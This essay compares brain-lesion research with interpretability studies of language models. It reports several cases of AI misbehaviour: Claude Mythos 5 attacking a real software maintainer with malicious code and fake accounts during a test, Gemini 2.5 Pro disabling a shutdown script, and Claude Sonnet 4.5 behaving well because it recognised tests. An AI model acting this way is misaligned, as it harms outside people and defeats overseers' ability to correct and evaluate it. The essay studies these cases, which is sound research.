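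By 2026 researchers had better statistical methods but still disagreed about whether some popular techniques could produce misleading maps. The largest recent dispute concerns lesion network mapping, which overlays patients' lesions on a map of connections in healthy brains. According to The Transmitter, more than 200 papers had used the method since 2015, and at least seven clinical trials were under way.

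In January 2026 Martijn van den Heuvel and colleagues argued in *Nature Neuroscience* that lesion network mapping tends to produce nearly the same network for every condition. The map of brain connections is like a table with one row for each part of the brain, and each lesion picks out some of the rows. If the lesions are widely scattered, the average of those rows will resemble the average of the whole table, whatever disorder the patients have.

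Shan Siddiqi and Michael Fox, two leading users of the method, replied that they already tested whether a network was specific to a condition. When they reanalysed their data, they found that the network was specific. Van den Heuvel doubts that extra tests can solve a problem that comes from drawing every network from the same map. František Váša, a neuroscientist outside both groups, thinks the critique showed a worrying amount of overlap but did not show that the maps contain no information about particular conditions.

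The dispute resembles the one over the consistency fallacy. For example, a map that matches a theory of depression is poor evidence for that theory if lesions that cause an unrelated disorder would have produced the same map. Siddiqi and Fox's tests address this possibility, so papers that omitted them deserve less trust. Even a specific network may not explain much about individuals. A 2020 study found that the method could not predict patients' difficulties after a stroke.

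### Putting patients and scans together

Price proposes using evidence from patients and imaging together instead of treating them as rival sources. She wants researchers to collect lesion scans, behavioural tests and functional imaging from large groups of patients, and to compare the patients with healthy people.

Imaging data could help researchers interpret associations between deficits. If patients who cannot recognise words also tend to have trouble with objects, functional imaging of healthy people can show whether the two abilities activate separate neighbouring areas. Scans of the patients can show whether their strokes damaged one area, both, or the connections between them.

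The data could also help explain why similar lesions affect people differently, as in Price's two patients with damage to the left angular gyrus. Suppose that healthy people can read a word by either of two pathways, and that most favour one. Damage to one pathway may then impair reading in someone who favours it, until the other takes over, but barely affect someone who favours the other. Researchers could estimate how common each preference is among healthy volunteers, then look for characteristics, such as age or performance on other tests, that predict which pathway a person favours.

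In the argument over semantic dementia, Woollams and colleagues had no independent evidence that MA, EB and MG relied little on meaning when they read. An indicator developed in healthy readers could provide such evidence if it still worked after the disease had begun. A scan made after the damage cannot show directly which pathway a patient used before. Price therefore expects researchers to need repeated rounds of lesion, behavioural and imaging studies, both in patients with carefully matched lesions and in patients with very different ones.

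## What have failures revealed about mechanisms inside language models?

Researchers with full access to a large language model can record every number it computes and damage it on purpose. They can't record everything that happens in a reader's brain or deliberately damage it. Large language models are connectionist networks, far larger than the ones Plaut and Bullinaria lesioned. Even a complete recording doesn't reveal how a model works, because training sets billions of connection strengths without labelling any of them.

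*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as the study of a neural network's inner computations, with the aim of translating them into algorithms people can understand. Some of this research starts from errors, as cognitive neuropsychology does, but the errors come from undamaged networks.

### Features, circuits and interventions

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One common method splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers. Attention layers move information to each token from the tokens before it. For example, if "baseball" appears earlier, attention can remove the animal sense from the numbers for "bat". Other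 layers contain artificial neurons that process each token separately. At the end, the model gives every possible next token a probability, adds one of those tokens to the text and starts again.

Many neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for features, which are patterns of activity that represent something a person can recognise, such as Texas or a rhyming sound. Mathematically, a feature is a direction in the space of the network's possible activity. A circuit is a set of connected features that together carry out a task. It resembles a box-and-arrow model, except that researchers derive it from the network's own connections.

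A feature can be active without affecting the answer, just as a brain region can be active during a task that can be done without it. Researchers therefore test what a component contributes by intervening on it and seeing what changes. In ablation, they remove or silence the component, although other parts of the network may compensate. In activation patching, they record the component's activity while the model processes one prompt, then substitute it for the component's activity during another.

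Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used related interventions on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. When they asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it answered "Austin". It might have either memorised a link between the two cities or first identified the state as Texas.

The researchers found active features for Texas, which the prompt did not mention. When they suppressed the features for Dallas, those for Texas weakened and the model named other state capitals. They then suppressed the Texas features and switched on features for California, which they had found with a similar question about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". The model therefore used Texas as an intermediate step, though the researchers also found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

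To find such features, Lindsey and colleagues train a second network to imitate the model's neurons using 30 million features that are easier to interpret. They draw a graph of the features that influenced a particular answer. The second network imitates the model imperfectly and does not explain why the model's attention goes where it does, so they treat each graph as a hypothesis to test on the original model. They estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes.

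### A word repeated too often

In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues reported that language models asked to repeat a single word often began producing unrelated text after many repetitions. ChatGPT sometimes reproduced passages memorised from its training data. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 1, an early model from Meta, a long run of the word "poem". The model began to write about social change in the United States in the nineteenth century.

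Yona and colleagues traced these errors to the way a model identifies the beginning of a text, though the errors alone might suggest a faulty component for repeating words or keeping count. In many language models, later tokens give a very large share of their attention to the first token, whatever that token is, a pattern researchers call an attention sink. Earlier work had linked attention sinks to fluent writing, perhaps because they give the model a harmless place to put unneeded attention.

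A model must identify the first token before using it in this way. In Llama 2, parts of the first attention layer favour any token other than the current one. The first token has nothing before it, so it can attend only to itself, which leaves a distinctive pattern in the values that represent it. In a later layer, one or two neurons respond to this pattern by adding very large values, which attract attention in subsequent layers.

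This method fails when a token is repeated many times. A token surrounded by copies of itself receives almost the same information as a token that can attend only to itself. The words before the copies still contribute, but less with each repetition. If attention were spread evenly, five words of instruction would supply a third of the information after 10 repetitions but only about 1 per cent after 500. Yona and colleagues proved that, as the repetitions increase, the last copy becomes indistinguishable from a token on its own. The model then treats many of the copies as first tokens and gives them far too much attention.

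The researchers tested this account by silencing the one or two neurons in each of four models. This greatly reduced the abnormal values for both the repeated words and the real first token, so the fault and the normal mechanism depend on the same neurons.

Their repair left the first token alone. At every later position, it held the relevant neuron at its value for the second token, so the neuron could not create another sink. They tested the repair on three models and five standard tests, and no score changed by more than 2 points. They showed its effect on the failure only with examples, so their results don't show how often it works.

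Yona and colleagues' explanation also predicted that the model could fail without repetition. In Llama 2, different parts of the first attention layer handle different groups of tokens, so two different tokens from one group should disrupt the model in the same way as two copies of one token. Such pairs did produce the abnormally large values. A filter that checked only for repeated words would miss these pairs. But the researchers did not measure how often these inputs make the model fail.

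This is a strong example of a failure that led researchers to a normal mechanism, since the model uses attention sinks all the time. It is less clear how much the failure contributed, because researchers already knew about attention sinks from studying fluent text. The repeated words gave Yona and colleagues a reason to find out how a model creates attention sinks.

The explanation is also incomplete. Repeating some words, such as "dust", does not create attention sinks in Llama 2, and the other models identify the first token slightly differently. The explanation does not show why a model disrupted in this way should reproduce its training data.

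The number of repetitions needed to create a sink ranged from 450 in Llama 1 to 4,000 in a version of Llama 3. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, so these results do not show whether the leading models of late 2026 have the same weakness.

### Recognising a name without having the answer

Language models also hallucinate, which means they present made-up information as fact. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper he did not write. When they asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who worked on their study, it said it could not confidently name one.

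Training a language model to predict text encourages it to guess. After the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the name of some sport is a better prediction than a statement that the answer is unknown. Developers then train the model to admit when it lacks an answer. Lindsey and colleagues therefore looked for a mechanism that normally prevents hallucinations, rather than one that creates them.

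The researchers began with two questions the model handled well. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it could find no record of him, and when asked about Michael Jordan, it answered "Basketball". The researchers found a group of "can't answer" features that seemed to be active by default whenever a user asked a question. Unfamiliar names activated these features further. For Michael Jordan, features that represented a known person or a known answer suppressed them, which allowed the model to answer.

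When the researchers switched on the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, the model named a sport apparently at random. When they suppressed those features during the question about Jordan, its replies sometimes suggested uncertainty.

The circuit offered an explanation for the false answer about Karpathy. The model recognised his name, so some of the "known answer" features became active and suppressed the "can't answer" features, even though the model could not name one of his papers. The "known answer" features were less active than for Jordan, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Activating the same kind of features for Batson made the model invent a paper.

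These interventions show that the features can cause or prevent a hallucination, but not how many hallucinations arise this way, because Lindsey and colleagues reported no overall rate. They often had to push the features far beyond their usual levels of activity. They also predicted that switching on the "unknown name" features would make the model refuse to answer the question about Jordan, but it did not. They concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

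Javier Ferrando and colleagues found something similar in a different model, Google's small Gemma 2 2B. They identified features for known and unknown people and things, and showed that these features affect whether the model attempts an answer. A later project, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, points out that they tested this only in English. Models still invent facts in late 2026, but two studies of older models cannot show whether newer ones do so for the same reason.

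A model that recognises a name can usually answer a simple question about the person, and in ordinary text only the first token looks like a first token. The false citation and the failure on repeated words occurred where these patterns did not hold. An error can therefore expose a shortcut that works well enough the rest of the time. But neither error was enough to identify the mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues had to examine successful answers and appropriate refusals before they could explain the false citation.

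### Starting from something the model does well

Many researchers have started from an ability instead of a failure. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues described a circuit that GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, uses to identify the indirect object of a sentence, such as the person who receives a gift. Lindsey and colleagues studied several abilities in Claude 3.5 Haiku, including writing rhymes.

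One language model followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It might have written most of the second line and picked a rhyming word at the end, or it might have chosen "rabbit" in advance and written towards it. Either method can produce a good couplet, so the couplet is poor evidence of which one the model used.

Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break before the second line, although the researchers had expected the model to improvise. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model changed the middle of the second line so that it led naturally to "habit". The same kind of intervention had no effect at other positions.

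They then took 25 poems at random and switched on features for either "rabbit" or "green" at the planning stage. The model ended its line with that word 70 per cent of the time. This result measures an effect more clearly than either study of failures does. However, the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or their method may have missed some plans.

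As in Mack and colleagues' brain scans of people sorting objects, the useful evidence came from inside the system, and no error was necessary.

In another example, the model adds 36 and 59 using two pathways. One estimates the size of the answer, and the other works out its last digit using a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Together they give 95. If the model had often answered 85 or 105, those errors might have suggested that it could get the last digit right and the size wrong, but it answered correctly, so there were no errors to learn from.

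The researchers also found the "6 plus 9" feature active in text that did not look like arithmetic. In one case, the model had to supply the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. Someone who studied only mistakes in sums would have had little reason to look for the feature in a list of references.

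When asked how it had added 36 and 59, the model said that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method taught in school, but the researchers found no sign of it in the circuit. The model had presumably learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text, and had learned to do addition separately. It therefore failed to describe its own method even though its answer was correct.

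Studies of competence are also biased, because researchers choose abilities that they expect to be able to explain. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are a biased sample. Researchers who study failures at least have to confront behaviour that nobody designed. In these few studies, though, the conclusions were convincing because of the interventions, whether the researchers started from a success or an error.

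### When behaviour is the only evidence

Researchers often cannot see inside a model or do not know which features to look for, so they have to work much as Marshall and Newcombe did, by changing the task and studying the errors.

Keller and Eisenmann describe an example from research on whether language models can track other people's beliefs. In a standard test, someone finds a closed bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". A person who understands beliefs should predict that the finder expects chocolate. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, passed tests like this. Tomer Ullman then made the bag transparent, so the finder could see the popcorn. The model still often answered as if the label had misled the finder, and Ullman doubted that it was tracking beliefs at all.

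In 2025 Pi and colleagues found that many such errors disappeared when they spelled out what the changed details implied, for example that someone can see what is inside a transparent bag. This suggests that the model had trouble working out what the person could see, not what the person would then believe. Patients' semantic errors are ambiguous in the same way. The extra explanation also makes the test easier, so passing it is weaker evidence of an ability to track beliefs. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, so its errors are not a good guide to current models.

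A more serious case began in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise that involved retrieving protected data from a simulated network. The model also had access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the most severe run, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported that no real-world harm resulted.

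In its written reasoning, the model had described the people it targeted as part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether this mistaken belief explained the attack. They recreated the situation just before the model submitted the code, this time with simulated responses and no internet connection. Models on long tasks often work from a summary of what they have done. The researchers edited this model's summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise.

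The researchers then either let the model continue its task or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise. Once they had added about four pieces of evidence, the model answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Yet when it continued the task, it attacked in every run they observed, even with 16 pieces of evidence. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

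The instruction made a large difference, so the model's conduct was not completely fixed, but evidence that changed its stated judgement had not changed what it did. Five other models also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, was the exception. The size of this gap between judgement and conduct depended on what the researchers asked. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models.

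Järviniemi and colleagues placed eight models in 100 simulated scenarios to see whether such attacks were limited to one situation. The table shows how often each model attempted the last stage of an attack on someone outside the exercise, and the main reason stated in its written reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Attempted the last stage | Main stated reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
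| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Counting failures would not distinguish Opus 5.5 from GPT-5.5, because they have the same score. But if their stated reasons are accurate, GPT-5.5 might attack when it has an easier opportunity.

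The table is also only partly informative about current models. The newer Claude models rarely or never attempted the last stage, but they were much more likely than Mythos 5 to raise the possibility that researchers were testing their alignment, meaning whether they act as people intend. Mythos 5 did so in only 2 per cent of runs. The newer models may be safer, or they may be better at recognising a test. GPT-6 Astra had the second-highest rate, but in 89 per cent of runs it stated that the responses it was receiving were fabricated, so it is hard to know what it would do with real ones.

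### What the gap leaves undetermined

The difference between Mythos 5's answers and its actions is a dissociation between judging an action and carrying it out. The model may not have judged the attack wrong during the task, because the direct question may have created the judgement it was supposed to measure. Asking whether the maintainer is real makes the model consider the matter, which a long technical task may not do. Depending on the model, 11 to 57 per cent of the runs that ended in an attack included any explicit reasoning about real-world harm.

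Järviniemi and colleagues favour another explanation, which they call "motivated reasoning". They listed 15 kinds of argument about the maintainer that they considered clearly invalid, and Mythos 5 used them more than any other model they compared. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although a human using such an assistant would have the same file. All the invalid arguments they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have allowed the model to continue.

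That one-sidedness is suggestive, but the maintainer really was human, and people who know the right answer may be less likely to notice a bad argument for it. The researchers may therefore have overlooked weak arguments that the maintainer was human. Their better evidence is that less capable Claude models made fewer of these mistakes, so a simple lack of ability is unlikely to explain them.

Another possibility is that the model's stated judgement is misleading. Developers train models to give responsible answers to direct questions about harm, and this training may have affected the model's answers more than its behaviour during long tasks. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the training generalised differently to the two situations, but say that testing this would require detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model.

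The model's written reasoning cannot settle the matter, because it comes from the system being studied. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, gave a plausible but wrong explanation of how it does addition. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* argues that conversation alone cannot distinguish real introspection from a made-up account. The study therefore placed representations of known concepts inside models and checked whether the models reported them. Sometimes they did, which suggests that a model's reports about itself can be accurate but need an independent check.

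Activation patching could help distinguish two explanations for the attack. If researchers could identify how the model represents the maintainer as a real person when it answers the question, they could look for the same activity during the attack. If it was missing, they could add it and see whether the model stopped. If it was present, the model had represented the fact but something else had outweighed it. The model's behaviour in the replays is compatible with both explanations, which would call for different remedies.

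## How far does the comparison between patients and language models hold?

Nobody had damaged Claude Mythos 5 before its actions diverged from its stated judgement. A model failure is therefore less like a patient's error than a healthy person's slip, such as when a skilled reader in a hurry rhymes "pint" with "mint".

Slips are useful evidence because they come from the normal system, so researchers who study them don't need the transparency assumption about the effects of damage. For instance, when Llama 2 was disrupted by a word that appeared too many times, the neurons responsible were the ones it uses to mark the beginning of any text.

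But a slip doesn't involve the loss of any part of the system, so it is weaker evidence about which parts can work separately. An undamaged model may succeed at one task and fail at another only because the second is harder, or because it never learned the second during training. If it never learned the task, it is more like someone with developmental dyslexia than someone who has had a stroke.

In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) discuss a similar ambiguity in how models recall facts. A model may fail to name the capital of France because it never learned the fact, or because the wording of the question kept it from producing what it had learned. They think a good account of the mechanism should distinguish these failures, even if the wrong answers look alike.

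Their example of such an account is a simple algorithm. Given "France" and "capital", the model raises the scores of words associated with France, of words associated with capitals, and of words associated with the two together. It then adds up the scores and picks the highest. If this account is right, a model that never learned the fact should not raise the score of "Paris" in response to "France". A model that learned the fact but fails because of the wording should still raise that score, though it may fail to raise the scores of capitals. Researchers could look for this difference inside the model, using a failure to test a mechanism they had already proposed.

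### Damage on purpose

Ablation resembles brain damage more closely, and it avoids several difficulties of studying patients. The damage from a stroke follows the blood vessels, but researchers can choose exactly which part of a model to silence. They can record the model's activity before and after, whereas Laganaro and colleagues had a recording from before their patient's stroke only by luck. Researchers can also undo the damage and silence something else. Because they can lesion identical copies of one model, they don't have to assume that the two systems were alike before the damage, as they must when comparing MP and WB.

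In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) consider this kind of causal evidence a notable advantage of working with models. In people, researchers have to rely on accidental injuries or magnetic stimulation, which is much less precise.

Glymour had to imagine that every possible pattern of damage would eventually turn up in some patient. Researchers can produce any pattern in a model, but there are too many to try them all. Attention layers consist of separate units called heads, each of which moves information between tokens in its own way. A model with 1,000 heads has 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million sets of three.

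Researchers also have to decide what replaces a component's normal output. They can use zeros (zero ablation), the component's average output (mean ablation) or its output for an unrelated text (resample ablation). The choice can change the result, as Guest and colleagues found when they damaged older networks in different ways. Components rarely produce zeros in normal use, so zero ablation may give later layers inputs that never occurred in training. The model may then do worse for reasons unrelated to what the component does.

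Hanna and colleagues use this point to question a 2024 study in which Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues reported a "language network" inside language models. AlKhamissi's group selected the neurons whose activity differed most between sentences and lists of non-words, a comparison that brain-imaging researchers use to locate language areas. Setting these neurons' outputs to zero harmed the models. But a few neurons in language models have values up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer, and a search for large differences is likely to pick them out. Even rounding those values can ruin a model's performance. The models may therefore need these neurons for everything they do, not specifically for language, and the original experiment does not rule this out.

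### When other components compensate

Patients may take months to learn to compensate for a deficit, but a language model can partly compensate for a missing component while it is still processing the same text. Interpretability researchers call this self-repair. Kevin Wang and colleagues observed it in the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to identify indirect objects. When they ablated the attention heads that normally supply the right name, other heads partly took over that function.

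Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured how much of it happens on ordinary text. Each component adds its output to a running total, and the model converts the final total into a score for every possible next token. The amount that a head contributes straight to the correct token's score is its direct effect. If nothing compensated for the loss of the head, the score would fall by that amount. They therefore define

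self-repair = change in the score − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to the score of the correct token. If replacing its output with something unrelated lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5), or 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda replaced the output of one head at a time in models from several families, using up to a million tokens of text. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete. It varied so much between tokens that a head's average could be misleading, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

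Part of this self-repair is a side effect of arithmetic. Before a model scores the possible tokens, it divides the running total by a number that reflects the total's overall size. If a head was pushing in the same direction as other components, removing its output makes the total smaller. The model then divides by a smaller number, so the remaining contributions count for more:

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

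Here S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ is the divisor after it. Suppose the original score was 15, the head contributed 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.3 and the second is −0.51, so the score falls by only 0.21. A change of about 2 per cent in the divisor offsets more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate, as a rough guide, that this rescaling makes up for around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average.

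Other self-repair comes from neurons that normally cancel part of a head's contribution. If a head adds 1 to a score and later neurons subtract 0.7 in response, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. Some attention heads also cancel part of other heads' contributions. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), Callum McDougall and colleagues removed the three main heads that supply the name in Wang's task. Two heads that normally suppress copying of the name accounted for 39 per cent of the self-repair.

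The model learns nothing after the damage, so none of this is recovery in the medical sense. Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that these mechanisms were for repair, but the rescaling changed their minds about at least part of it. They also discuss the idea that each layer refines the running total, which serves as a draft answer. A later head would then do a job whenever an earlier head had left it undone. In support of this, the backup heads in Wang's task also supply names in other texts without any ablation. But some heads that do very basic jobs do not seem to have backups.

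When an ablation has little effect, the component may be unimportant, or other components may be compensating for it. Neuroscientists face the same ambiguity when an animal recovers from a permanent lesion, as *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* explains. *Methods matter*, a primer on lesion techniques in animals, describes how researchers resolved it in one case. Primates have two brain structures that can each trigger rapid eye movements. Permanent damage to either structure causes only a temporary deficit, but damage to both causes a lasting one. Researchers can likewise ablate a model component together with its likely backups.

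Interventions can also make a component look more important than it is. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, temporarily silenced a brain region called Nif in songbirds, which severely disrupted their courtship songs. Yet birds recover their songs after permanent damage to Nif. The researchers found that silencing Nif had disturbed HVC, a region further along the song pathway. After a permanent lesion, this disturbance faded within days and the song returned.

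*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares the songbirds with self-repair, because in both cases the result of an intervention depends partly on how the rest of the system responds. But self-repair hides some of what a component contributes, whereas silencing Nif made its contribution look larger than it was. Researchers therefore can't correct for both errors by assuming that ablation always understates a component's importance.

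Self-repair is less of a problem for researchers who only want to list the components that matter for a task. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, and these would stay on the list even if ablation understated their effects. Borderline components could still end up in the wrong group.

### Do different abilities use different circuits?

The modularity assumption is also open to question in language models. Kyle Mahowald and colleagues distinguish formal linguistic competence, getting the form of language right, from functional competence, using language to reason, recall facts or follow a situation. They hold that the two are separate in the human brain. The men with severe aphasia who could still do arithmetic are an example.

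Hanna and colleagues looked for the same separation in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers. They chose five formal tasks, such as continuing "The keys on the cabinet" with "are", and five functional ones, such as naming a country's capital or remembering which box contains an apple. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do the job almost as well as the whole model. They tested a circuit by feeding the rest of the model activity from a misleading version of the text, such as one about a single key. The measure of success was

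F = (m_C − m_∅) / (m − m_∅)

Here m is the score of the whole model on the correct text, m_∅ is its score on the misleading text, and m_C is its score when only the circuit receives activity from the correct text. If these scores are 0.8, −0.8 and 0.56, F is 1.36 divided by 1.6, or 0.85. Hanna and colleagues required each circuit to have an F of at least 0.85.

They then measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections they shared by the number that belonged to either circuit. For example, two circuits of 100 connections each that share 20 have an overlap of 20/180, or 0.11. They also tested how well the circuit for one task could perform another, again using F.

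| Pair of tasks | Median overlap | Median F on the other task |
|---|---|---|
| Both formal | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Both functional | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction |

Circuits for two formal tasks overlap only slightly more than circuits for one formal and one functional task, which is little evidence of a shared system for formal tasks. The second measure gives some support for a division, because circuits did better on other tasks of their own kind, although they did badly on nearly everything. When Hanna and colleagues grouped the tasks by which circuits could perform them, the formal tasks formed a separate group. This grouping was clearer when they built circuits from whole components or single neurons instead of connections.

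Whether two abilities have separate mechanisms therefore depends on what researchers count as sharing. Bullinaria and Plaut had a similar difficulty deciding what to call a module. The results may also change with other tasks or a threshold other than 0.85.

This method tests which connections are enough for a task, whereas a patient's deficit shows what a task needs. To follow patient research more closely, researchers would remove the circuit for one task and see which other tasks suffered. The method also works best on tasks that the model does well. Hanna and colleagues note that if a model can't do a task, there may be no mechanism to find. They left out social reasoning because the models were generally poor at it. Researchers who begin with a failure therefore need a similar task on which the model succeeds.

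### From one model to the next

The universality assumption lets neuropsychologists draw conclusions about everyone from one patient. It is harder to defend for language models, which differ in design, size and training text. Even two models that share all three can differ if their training starts from different random connection strengths, as Hinton and Shallice found when they retrained their network.

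In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) asks what it would mean for two models to have the same mechanism. The mechanisms might do the same job, appear at the same stage of training, occupy similar positions in the network, interact with other components in similar ways, or have similar mathematical structures. Findings could carry over from one model to another in some of these respects but not others.

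Trott tested two of them, timing and position, using heads that attend to the token immediately before the current one. He examined nine training runs for each of four sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, with 14 million to 410 million parameters. In all four sizes, such heads emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. Larger models tended to develop them slightly earlier and more strongly. The heads' position was less predictable than their timing, and in the smallest models they tended to appear in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others.

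The curves for these heads' development had an average correlation of 0.99 between runs of the same size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. Any two curves that start low, rise once at about the same time and level off will correlate strongly, so these figures are weaker evidence of similarity than they may appear. Trott also measured only where the heads attended, not how they affected the model's predictions. He deliberately chose a very simple mechanism, so more complex ones may vary more.

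Hu and colleagues cite evidence that more abstract descriptions generalise better. Some algorithms stay much the same through training and across models of different sizes, even when different components carry them out. If this is generally true, a functional architecture may apply to more models than a list of attention heads and neurons, because the architecture leaves out location. That would favour the kind of description cognitive neuropsychologists preferred, provided it also specifies what each component does.

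Researchers could instead give up general claims and study important models one at a time. Trott quotes a 2020 paper by Chris Olah and colleagues, who wrote that if models do not share mechanisms, researchers would have to do this and "hope they stop changing every year". Models have kept changing since then, and a series of them is also less representative than it might appear, since developers build them for their own commercial or research purposes and rarely release several training runs of the same design.

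### Should researchers start from failures?

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) argues for organising research around problems that matter for safety. Attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks had disappointed the company's interpretability team, which listed self-repair among the obstacles. The team now wants each project to have a proxy task, a measurable test on current models that tracks progress towards a larger goal. Nanda (2025) made the same case in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Many of the programme's examples begin with unwanted behaviour, though it is not limited to failures.

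One reason to start there is that failures can do harm. Google DeepMind proposes a "science of misalignment" in a companion post, in which researchers would rigorously investigate why a model took a harmful action.

Failures also make it easier to judge whether a method works. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activity into features. It measured progress partly by how accurately the features reproduced that activity, but did not know how much a given improvement mattered. The team learned more by testing the method on practical tasks. Sparse autoencoders did poorly on several, including making a model forget information, but were useful for discovering unexpected things inside models.

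Vilas and colleagues offer a third reason to study failures, although they do not argue that research should begin there. A proposed mechanism should explain when an ability breaks down as well as when it works, so a failure it cannot explain suggests that the mechanism is incomplete or wrong.

Google DeepMind's main example concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model. Its rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0 per cent. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activity that represented this awareness. When they subtracted that direction, the rate rose to about 8 per cent.

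Google DeepMind notes that the researchers achieved this with a very incomplete understanding of the model. But it also warns that such an intervention can change behaviour through side effects, so some of the misbehaviour might have come from the intervention itself, as with the songbirds. The 8 per cent is good evidence that the original score was misleading, but weaker evidence of how the model would behave outside a test.

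Lambon Ralph's complaint about collecting fascinating patients suggests an objection to starting from failures. AI researchers have similar reasons to write about the most alarming transcript and ignore many ordinary mistakes, but the alarming transcript may have unusual causes.

Another danger is that a successful repair can be mistaken for an explanation. Researchers at Google DeepMind investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When the researchers told it that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied.

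The researchers concluded that the model had simply been confused. That is plausible, and the result does not fit a hidden determination to avoid shutdown at any cost. But the new instruction might also have worked because it was firm enough to override a weak tendency to keep going. Its success does not show which explanation is right, and once a repair works, researchers may have little incentive to find out.

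Researchers can also understand something about a model without knowing how to repair it. Vilas and colleagues cite work by Peter Hase and colleagues on editing facts in GPT models, in which finding the layers that carried a fact did not show researchers where to intervene to change it. Vilas and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers had located a component without working out step by step how the model produced its answer, much like drawing a box in a diagram without specifying what happens inside it.

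*The pragmatic interpretability trap* criticises judging interpretability by a chosen practical measure. Google DeepMind accepts that such measures can mislead. A lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" would do very well on a test full of such admissions, but miss a model that deceived people more carefully.

Targets can also disappear as models improve. Google DeepMind therefore discourages most work on tiny or artificial models, whose quirks may not generalise, and recommends studying the most advanced models. This only postpones the problem, because those models soon become old too. The team argues more convincingly that researchers can still learn which methods work, even though most findings about a current model will not be useful for future ones. This answer makes sense for a programme that aims to develop tools, but it is less satisfactory for anyone who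 wants lasting knowledge of how language models work.

One commenter on the post objected that planning research around its expected impact discourages the open-ended curiosity behind many major discoveries, and doubted that Newton or Darwin could have predicted the uses of their theories. Another replied that most progress comes from small steps. The post concedes that the most important insights may come from undirected work, and that part of the field should continue it. The team disagrees about how large that part should be.

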